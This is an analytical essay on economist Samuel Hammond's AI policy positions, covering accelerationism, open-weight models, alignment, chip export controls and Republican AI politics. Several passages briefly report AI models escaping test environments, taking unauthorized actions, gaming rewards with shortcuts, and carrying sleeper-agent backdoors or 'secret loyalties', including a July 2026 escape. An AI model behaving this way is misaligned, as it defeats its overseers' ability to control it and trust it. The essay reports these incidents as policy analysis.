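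Hammond also describes effective altruism and e/acc as two sides of one rationalist coin, the first rooted in Christian humanism and the second in Nietzschean atheism. Mowshowitz rejected both accounts of their roots. Effective altruists call themselves utilitarians, he wrote, and people should believe them. He thought Nietzsche would have been furious to be credited with e/acc, which he saw as a mischievous inversion of effective altruism that plays with "memes and vibes". That description fits much of what the movement posts online, but the 2022 notes do make a real argument, though a weak one. Hammond's Nietzschean label does capture the indifference expressed in the notes to whether biological humans carry intelligence into the future, but it fits Andreessen badly because he wants people to remain in charge.

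### Is superintelligence a choice?

Hammond thinks the spread of AI through the economy is inevitable, but he calls a unified superintelligence "an ideological goal, not a fait accompli". He also discussed this on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating*. In 2024 he thought two or three American companies were driving the race to build a unified superintelligence and had considerable freedom to act differently. He listed "If I didn't, someone else would" among the excuses people use to override their own moral limits.

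He reasoned that language models trained to predict human writing would level off at about human ability, and that going further would take other methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This made superintelligence look like a separate project that a company could decline. But the labs adopted reinforcement learning because customers wanted models that could reason and finish long tasks. A company can now move toward superintelligence by improving a product it already sells, without a distinct decision to pursue it.

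Mowshowitz expected something like this. He agreed that the decision belonged to a few companies in 2024, but asked how long that would last and whether anyone could make it in practice. He thought that superintelligence would be extremely hard to avoid altogether, but that people still had a lot of control over its form.

Hammond's own emphasis has also shifted from declining to build superintelligence to preparing for it. When FAI renamed its program in November 2026, he wrote that systems of the kind he calls Super Intelligence may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain, and called this "an urgent question of national readiness". Preparing for such systems does not require believing that nobody could have prevented them.

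At Manifest 2026, a forecasting conference, Hammond discussed the philosopher Nick Land with Matt Southey of the magazine *The Latecomer*. Land, an intellectual forerunner of e/acc, is known for describing capitalism and machine intelligence as a single process that escapes human control. Drayson reports that their discussion of Land moved from his circle in the 1990s to Robin Hanson's ideas about cultural drift and then Hegel, and ended with China and the philosophy of history. Hammond's theses leave more room for human decisions than Land does. Asking a lab to hold back would be pointless if events were fully determined.

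Hammond would worry about even a well-aligned superintelligence. He calls the creation of one "a direct threat to the sovereign", meaning the state. A government claims the final say within its territory, and a company with a system that could outplan the government's armies and agencies would put that claim in doubt, even if the system obeyed every order. The government would then have a strong motive to seize the system, and other governments would have a motive to act before the first government could use it. Accelerationists who distrust the state have reason to take this seriously, because building a superintelligence could provoke the takeover they fear.

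### Shared power and the demand for surveillance

Accelerationists usually answer fears about concentrated power by proposing to give AI to everyone. Hammond thinks this could backfire. In the theses, he writes that "maximally democratized AI" could hasten the rise of an AI Leviathan, because it would cause "irreversible negative externalities" (harms to third parties that nobody can undo) that would lead people to demand surveillance and social control.

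Hammond takes the mechanism from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. As technology gives each person more power, people have more ways to injure one another. He argues in *AI and Leviathan* that when living side by side becomes dangerous enough, a society ends up with either civil conflict or harsh enforcement. If one person in a million would release a dangerous virus once an AI showed them how, a country of 340 million people would have 340 attackers, and frightened voters would probably accept inspections they now find intolerable.

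Hammond gives China as his example of a state that reacted this way. Its leaders studied the uprisings in Egypt and Tunisia and then spent more on internet surveillance. In 2023 Chinese regulators drafted rules requiring user verification and security reviews for systems like ChatGPT. But China was a one-party state before the internet, so its reaction is weak evidence of how democracies would react. Hammond himself thought open societies were unlikely to adopt such strict controls.

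Mowshowitz agreed with the thesis and put it more strongly. He wrote that people who give everyone equally powerful AI will not get "a crypto libertarian paradise", and that universal surveillance of electronics is about the best they could hope for. An accelerationist should dispute the premise that the harms would be irreversible. Spam filters and antivirus software contained earlier abuses without a police state, and Hammond expects defensive technology to provide most of the protection against lesser dangers such as deepfakes. The two sides could agree about deepfakes and still disagree about engineered viruses, against which a good defense may come too late.

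### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download it, change it and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall it later. In 2024 Hammond called open source "mostly a red-herring", although his fears about democratized AI might suggest that he would oppose such releases.

He reasoned that the most dangerous models would be expensive to train, at least initially, so only large companies could build them and the government should watch those companies. He also argued that no major open model had yet been dangerous, that some had brought immense benefits, and that restricting open models could keep defensive tools from spreading. But he wanted developers to publish their training data and code along with the weights, because otherwise users cannot check a model for "sleeper agents", hidden behaviors that appear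 only when something triggers them. He ended with a warning that "releasing an exotic animal into the wild is a felony".

Several of Hammond's predictions about open models have not held up well. He expected the gap between closed and open models to grow, and Mowshowitz gave that a 75% chance. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* put the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones, as they had been for several years. Hammond could reply that when progress speeds up, a constant delay in months means a growing difference in ability. He also predicted that within two years leading models would be so capable that even many open-source advocates would consider them too dangerous to release. Mowshowitz put the chance of this at about 25%, expecting advocates to hold out until a catastrophe.

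The advocates did hold out. On July 24, 2026, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and Meta urged policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, 2026). Kimi is a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. In their letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, the companies compare open models to the open-source software on which American engineers and entrepreneurs built their businesses. They argue that outsiders cannot see how closed models fail, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They say open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses.

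Others put more weight on competition. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), of Andreessen's firm, argue in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that the next contest will be over who supplies the best platform for building models. They say startups and researchers around the world will choose open tools because they are cheap and easy to modify. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalizing open models would give other countries the lead in them.

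This coalition also counts against Hammond's 2024 claim that the argument over open source was mainly about Meta. Mowshowitz had objected that open-source advocates hold deep philosophical views. By 2026 they also had large commercial interests, and some of the world's biggest companies supported openness. That complicates the accelerationist claim that incumbents are the ones who gain from restraint.

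The comparison with software is only partly convincing. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers can publish a fix that protects everyone who installs it, but if an open model turns out to help plan attacks, an attacker can keep using the old copy. Open models also help defenders. Astral Codex Ten reports that Hugging Face used one to investigate the July attack on its systems.

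Hammond's two positions on openness are hard to reconcile. If open models trail the frontier by six months, monitoring the labs gives society about six months' notice before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone. Astral Codex Ten finds some comfort in that interval, since well-aligned closed models could use it to warn people and prepare defenses. But Hammond's main argument about institutions is that they take years to adapt. By his own reasoning, open weights are a red herring only until an open model copies the first seriously dangerous one. He returned to the subject with Wright in August 2026, in *Fasten Your Bot-belts*, where one topic was "How is open-source AI like DEI?" DEI refers to the diversity, equity and inclusion programs that many American conservatives oppose.

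### From easier alignment to the sorcerer's apprentice

In 2023 Hammond forecast that alignment would get easier as models grew. This was reasonable to expect of systems that mostly imitated human writing, since larger ones are better at working out what people mean. By mid-2025, when he spoke to the Center for Humane Technology, he thought the forecast had come true.

Others took a similar view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on the problem. In January, David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

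Hammond's 2024 theses were more guarded than his interviews. One said that "RL-based threat models have been discounted prematurely", meaning that people had dismissed the dangers of reinforcement learning too quickly. Mowshowitz was unsure what Hammond meant and gave the claim only about 40%. It now looks like one of the better theses. Training a model to imitate people gives it a fairly human sense of what a request means, but training it to succeed at tasks also rewards unintended shortcuts. A model can therefore understand its instructions better than its predecessor did and still be more likely to get around them.

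By August 2026, several leading developers and the UK AI Security Institute had reported models that broke out of test environments or took unauthorized actions. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, published on August 12, Hammond wrote that Goethe's poem about the enchanted broom "captures the current state of AI alignment". In the poem, the apprentice chops the broom in half to stop it, but then has two brooms fetching water at twice the speed.

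This is a large change from 2025, but he was describing the methods of the day, not claiming that alignment is impossible. His view on whether AI could improve itself suddenly and explosively has changed less. In 2024 he thought limits on computing power made a leap to godlike intelligence unlikely, but he already warned that self-improvement could produce dangerously powerful systems on existing hardware. Nine days before the essay appeared, Wright and Hammond discussed whether self-improving AI should be a red line or is a distraction.

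The change affects Hammond's dispute with e/acc more than his dispute with libertarians, because the latter does not depend on whether AI systems obey their users. In 2023 Hammond and the accelerationists could both assume that AI systems would largely follow instructions, and argue about what people would instruct them to do. Andreessen's promise that people will remain the masters of technology depends on that assumption, which Hammond no longer takes for granted.

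## The dispute among conservatives: what a Republican government should do about AI

### Two answers on the right

David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom President Trump made his AI czar, spoke for the tech right inside the White House. According to The Week's *AI*, Trump followed Sacks's advice when he repealed Joe Biden's AI safety orders, lifted export controls on AI chips and threatened to sue states that passed their own AI laws.

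The tech right wants preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws, because a company usually releases one model to the whole country. The strictest state's rules can then end up applying in the other 49. Startups would also have the hardest time complying with fifty sets of rules.

Populists and social conservatives answer that markets will not protect work, family or human dignity. A lonely 13-year-old cannot bargain with a chatbot that poses as his girlfriend, and the company may earn more the longer he keeps chatting. Work gives people a place in their family and town as well as an income, so a government check would not make up for losing it. In late 2025 Senator Josh Hawley joined Democrats in sponsoring one bill to ban AI companions for minors and another to make companies report layoffs due to AI. Conservatives like him think that canceling state protections before Congress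 has passed any of its own would leave families unprotected.

Hammond sides with the tech right on most regulation and with the populists on selling chips to China. He also wants the government to watch the leading labs more closely than the tech right was willing to accept in 2025.

### Watch a few companies, deregulate the rest

Hammond's 2024 theses, carried by the Foundation for American Innovation, begin with the claim that people can be ambivalent about most AI regulation and still want the government to monitor frontier labs. He would identify those labs by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A company whose training run passed a set threshold would have to test the model for dangers and disclose the results. He calls this "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets", but intends it to be temporary.

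Many free-market conservatives would rather regulate harmful uses of AI than the technology itself. Hammond replies that rules about use often apply much more broadly, citing the European Union's AI Act. Every bank, school and hospital that uses AI may have to comply with such rules, while a compute threshold affects only a few companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose replies to the theses are often critical, strongly agreed. He added that the threshold's mistakes do little harm because, at worst, a company that spent a fortune on a weak model has to test it anyway.

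Missing a dangerous model could do more harm than covering a harmless one. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, so officials would have to keep lowering it. Much of newer models' ability also comes from the computing they do while working on an answer, which a training threshold does not count.

Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that he would declare a "jubilee" on existing regulations in most other sectors, a reference to the ancient practice of canceling debts. He thinks many current rules are becoming outdated, though he still wants society to have rules. For example, new drugs must pass three phases of human trials. AI may one day predict a drug's effects well enough to make some trials unnecessary, but the Food and Drug Administration could not drop them on its own, because the law requires them. Hammond's plan for these sectors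 is the least developed part of his program. A social conservative could fairly ask how he would tell an obsolete rule from one that still protects patients or workers.

He also wants government to adopt AI faster. In *AI Under Trump?*, a 2024 debate on The Cognitive Revolution, he complained that the Biden administration's reviews covered even AI that agencies already used. He said there were worries that the Postal Service would have to prove that a simple mail-sorting tool did not threaten anyone's rights. He would let civil servants experiment first and write the rules later, much as a university might wait to see where students walk before it paves the paths. But he warned that governments that buy a technology a few years too early can get stuck with an inferior version.

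Hammond acknowledged in November 2026 that faster adoption has another danger. Untested AI agents on government systems might have "secret loyalties", meaning that they covertly serve someone else. An agency can't let its staff experiment without permission and also test every agent thoroughly before anyone uses it, so Hammond's program needs a rule for which systems are too sensitive for experiments.

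### The "Manhattan Project for AI safety"

In May 2023 Hammond called in Politico for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety". Some people remember this as a proposal for the government to build AGI itself. In 2025, when one of his hosts at the Center for Humane Technology left out the word "safety", Hammond corrected him. He said a secret federal lab with a giant data center would be very dangerous and would move more slowly than private companies.

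His original proposal was closer to a government laboratory than this correction suggests. In a post explaining the essay, Hammond wrote that the government should compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture under officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. He sorted AI work into three tiers, modeled on the safety levels of biology labs:

- **Green:** Companies could carry on freely with products built on existing models. This covered almost all commercial work at the time.
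- **Orange:** Companies developing models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 would disclose their plans in confidence, accept outside audits and keep the models' weights private.
- **Red:** Companies could do the largest and riskiest training runs only in secure, government-owned data centers with no connection to outside networks.

The companies would still do the research, which is the main difference from a state-run lab. But Hammond also wanted the government to pay for models "far more powerful than what is currently economical by private actors", including some that might be dangerous. He thought this was the only way to learn what such models could do years before companies could afford to build them. If controlling them proved extremely hard, the project would provide real evidence for stopping.

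The case for isolated data centers looks stronger since OpenAI's model escaped in July 2026. Wright and Hammond revisited the proposal the following month, in a conversation that also covered the escape. The plan for government to stay ahead of industry now looks less practical. Hammond noted that the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, which he called pocket change for Washington, while GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train. But by 2025 Meta alone was spending more than twice that $24 billion a year, much of it on data centers. Washington would now struggle to stay years ahead of the companies, so overseeing their work is the more realistic part of the plan.

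### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes how supporters of the moratorium tried to save it in the Senate by renaming it a "temporary pause", cutting it to five years, exempting laws that apply to everyone and tying it to federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican worried about children and musicians, moved to strike it, and the Senate agreed 99 to 1.

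Hammond thought the moratorium rested on a "faulty assumption" about what slows AI down. In his view, the main obstacles are older laws on health care, finance and education, which the moratorium would have left largely unchanged. A hospital that wanted to use an AI doctor would still have faced medical licensing and malpractice law.

One of Hammond's 2024 theses advised states to avoid AI-specific rules, so he was not defending their right to regulate AI. Mowshowitz mostly agreed that this would be best, but saw a case for a California bill on frontier models because Congress was doing nothing. The same reasoning applies to Hammond's own program. In 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, which is close to the disclosure Hammond wants the federal government to require. A broad moratorium would have blocked such laws without replacing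 them with a federal one.

Hammond's objection is a strong account of how AI spreads through the economy, but it does not answer the labs' complaint about state rules on building models. A federal law that set one standard for frontier labs could satisfy both. His team has worked on federal legislation of this kind. Drayson reports that a 2026 draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included a request for $100 million for the federal center that evaluates AI models, in line with a recommendation by Hammond's colleague Daniel King. Transformer covered the bill under the headline *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

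### Chips for China

Hammond has openly opposed the administration on chips. He regards advanced chips as America's one structural advantage over China in AI, according to TBPN Digest's *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025), a summary of an April 2025 interview. China is far ahead in building power plants, and he said it had added 446 gigawatts of capacity in a year. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to fall just below the limits on exports to China, and Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth. Hammond wanted Washington to block the sales, but thought the Commerce Department was too busy with Trump's tariffs to do so.

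The administration did restrict the H20 that month, then reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that America should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", as Fortune (2025) reported. Sacks similarly argued that if Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, whose chips already compared well with those Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. Export controls would then give Huawei the customers and income it needs to catch up.

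Hammond and 19 others replied in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025). They wrote that the H20 was better than the restricted H100 at running finished models, a task that was becoming more important as models spent longer reasoning. They also argued that China's military would benefit from the H20 and that, because chips were scarce, each H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have gone to American companies.

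The two sides disagree mainly about whether to prioritize the next few years or the long run. Lutnick and Sacks were thinking about who will supply the world's chips in the long run, and they may be right that export controls speed up Huawei's progress. Hammond expects AI to become so powerful within a few years that he would accept a stronger Chinese chip industry later in exchange for an advantage now. Someone who expects slower progress in AI has good reason to prefer Sacks's strategy.

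In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to China. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia sellout to China threatens US national security* cited an estimate that the chip was nearly six times as powerful as the H20. Foreign policy hawks and nationalists, who seldom agree, both opposed the decision. Smith (2025), on the Heritage Foundation's side, had called the idea "a colossal mistake" in *Don’t Feed the Beast*. BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reported that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump who had signed the July letter with Hammond, dismissed the administration's theory as a "fantasy".

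Within days, Sacks himself had doubts. Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported his view that China was turning down the chips in favor of its own. If China doesn't buy the chips, it won't become dependent on them, though they also can't do much for its military.

In August 2026, Hammond and officials from American Compass and Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm, signed a letter to House Republican leaders. The letter, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), backs three bills that had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42–2, 42–0 and 36–8. One would write existing limits on chip sales into law, another would require technology that verifies where chips are, and the third would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment.

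The letter cites reports that China trained its Kimi K3 model on restricted Nvidia chips, at least partly on Chinese soil. If the reports are true, a leading Chinese lab still wanted American hardware badly enough to get around the controls, which suggests that the controls matter but can be evaded. Tracking chips is a sensible response to smuggling, though it doesn't address chips that companies sell legally.

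Hammond's libertarian critics would recognize a risk in stronger export controls. Although the bills concern hardware, they would give more work and importance to the Commerce Department, which had used its export powers against Anthropic only two months before the letter.

### Growth, faith and a middle path

Social conservatives also ask whether people should want what AI companies are trying to build. Hammond likes to tell a story about Kevin Roberts, the president of the Heritage Foundation, who spoke at FAI's tenth-anniversary gala in 2024. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Roberts about a superintelligence that might bring economic growth of 10% a year or more but also take humanity down a "post-human" branch of evolution. As Hammond retells it, Roberts said he loved the growth but, as a Christian conservative, did not want to become post-human.

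Hammond argues that Roberts may not be able to have the growth and stay human. Big technological changes tend to come as packages, he says, and people should be honest about what a package contains before they accept it. This warning is useful, but it fits awkwardly with his claim that society can have AI's medical and scientific benefits without a unified superintelligence. If that claim is right, Roberts could have much of the growth and still stay human.

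Hammond offers populists less comfort about jobs. He supports bringing factories back to America for national security, but expects them to be heavily automated. In the 2025 interview he joked that workers might earn several hundred thousand dollars a year to press the "on" button each morning. Populists who want factory work to support whole towns again would therefore not get most of the jobs back.

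In 2026 Hammond discussed a middle path with the conservative activist Christopher Rufo and the publisher Jonathan Keeperman on their BlazeTV show. Blaze Media quotes him as saying that America is on a "knife edge" between a Chinese-style surveillance state and anarchy. He wanted a state strong enough to enforce property, contracts and rights, but bound by the rule of law. He also thought America was very lucky that a friendly domestic company was first to build Mythos, an Anthropic model exceptionally good at hacking, because the country could repair its systems before others caught up.

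Keeperman granted that the companies were behaving benevolently so far, but asked whether the government had any more control over this technology than China did. Hammond admitted that the country was in a precarious position. Commerce's order to Anthropic in June showed that Washington could exert control when it wanted to, but not that it could do so under clear rules, which Hammond's middle path also requires.

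### The bet on Trump

In his 2024 theses, Hammond preferred Trump to Biden on AI. Mowshowitz disagreed, mainly because Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety and Trump had promised to repeal it. That summer Hammond developed his case for effective altruists in *The EA case for Trump 2024*. He borrowed a theory from the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who see the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. The dangers of AGI were still mostly theoretical, so few interest groups had a stake in them. Hammond therefore expected the Republicans, as the party driven by ideas, to respond better.

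Hammond's main example was Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's program to speed up Covid vaccines. No lobby had asked for it, he wrote, and he credited free-market economists in the administration with the preparatory work. He also reported from his work on Project 2025's AI policy committee that the people planning for a second Trump term took AGI seriously. Dean Ball discussed the argument about the parties in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*.

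Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, put the opposing case to Hammond before the election. He liked much of Hammond's program but said it looked nothing like that of the Republicans in office. In his view, they wanted to "drain the swamp" and showed no sign of caring about state capacity. He also thought Trump too erratic to trust in a crisis. Hammond replied that unpredictability was a reason to favor Trump for anyone who expected things to go badly by default. Labenz did not think the default was that bad.

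Hammond answered the charge that he had picked the wrong party by saying that Labenz was describing a media caricature. He said he worked with congressional offices every day and had been in reading groups where Republican members studied the economist Joan Robinson on employers' power over wages. That is some evidence that individual Republicans are thoughtful, but it doesn't address Labenz's doubt about whether such people would be in charge.

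Hammond conceded that the party lacks the experts it needs to run agencies, because educated voters have moved to the Democrats. He hoped people from technology would fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) runs the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship as one attempt to fill it, teaching conservative policy professionals in Washington about AI part-time over eight weeks. By mid-2026 the fellowship was finishing its third round, with fellows from government, industry, think tanks and universities. FAI also has an interest in these debates, since its *About Us* page lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among its donors. It lets staff hold their own views, and the oversight of the labs that Hammond calls for would apply to some of those donors.

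Trump's first moves went against Hammond's advice. On his first day back in office, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). The order had required companies to report very large training runs, and was the closest American equivalent to the compute threshold in Hammond's theses. Research funding also disappointed Hammond. His 2024 essay had cited JD Vance's support for a "substantial increase" in federal research spending. In February 2025, he told a House committee that such funding was "indispensable" (Hammond 2025, *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond*). Three months later, the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half.

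The administration changed course on AI in the spring of 2026, when it began to consider government reviews of new models. Frazier, in *The End of the AI Binary*, wrote that the old debate between accelerationists and doomers had collapsed within days. In June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary evaluations and early government access to frontier models. The speed of the reversal gives Hammond's theory some support, since a party with stronger ties to interest groups might have taken longer. But he had expected Republicans to act while the risks were still theoretical, and they acted only after it was clear what Mythos could do to other people's software. By then the country had gone about 17 months without Biden's reporting rule.

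### DOGE and "Super Intelligence"

Hammond had especially high hopes for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the team Elon Musk led to cut and reorganize the federal government. He thought that only something free of the usual political constraints could reform the bureaucracy fast enough for AI. By mid-2025 he called the result "a huge mixed bag". He described DOGE as a bull in a china shop, but praised its less visible work on technology, such as at the Department of Health and Human Services, where a friend of his was chief information officer. Employees there could not share files because their offices used different systems.

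Hammond explained that DOGE targeted the foreign aid agency USAID first because Trump had ordered a pause on foreign aid, not because Musk's team had a grudge against it. This is a fair defense of the team, but it strengthens Labenz's criticism. Hammond wanted a body that could ignore ordinary politics in order to modernize the state, and that same freedom let the president use it for other purposes. In 2025 he still said that, given what was known beforehand, something like DOGE had been necessary.

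FAI also followed the administration's lead when it renamed its AI program in November 2026. An executive order of September 29 had told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Hammond joked about the change, comparing it to the Gulf of America and releasing a browser extension that replaces "AI" with "SI" on every web page. But he wrote that FAI would reserve "Super Intelligence" for the most advanced systems, and he recommended that the administration do the same, since spam filters and chess programs are AI too.
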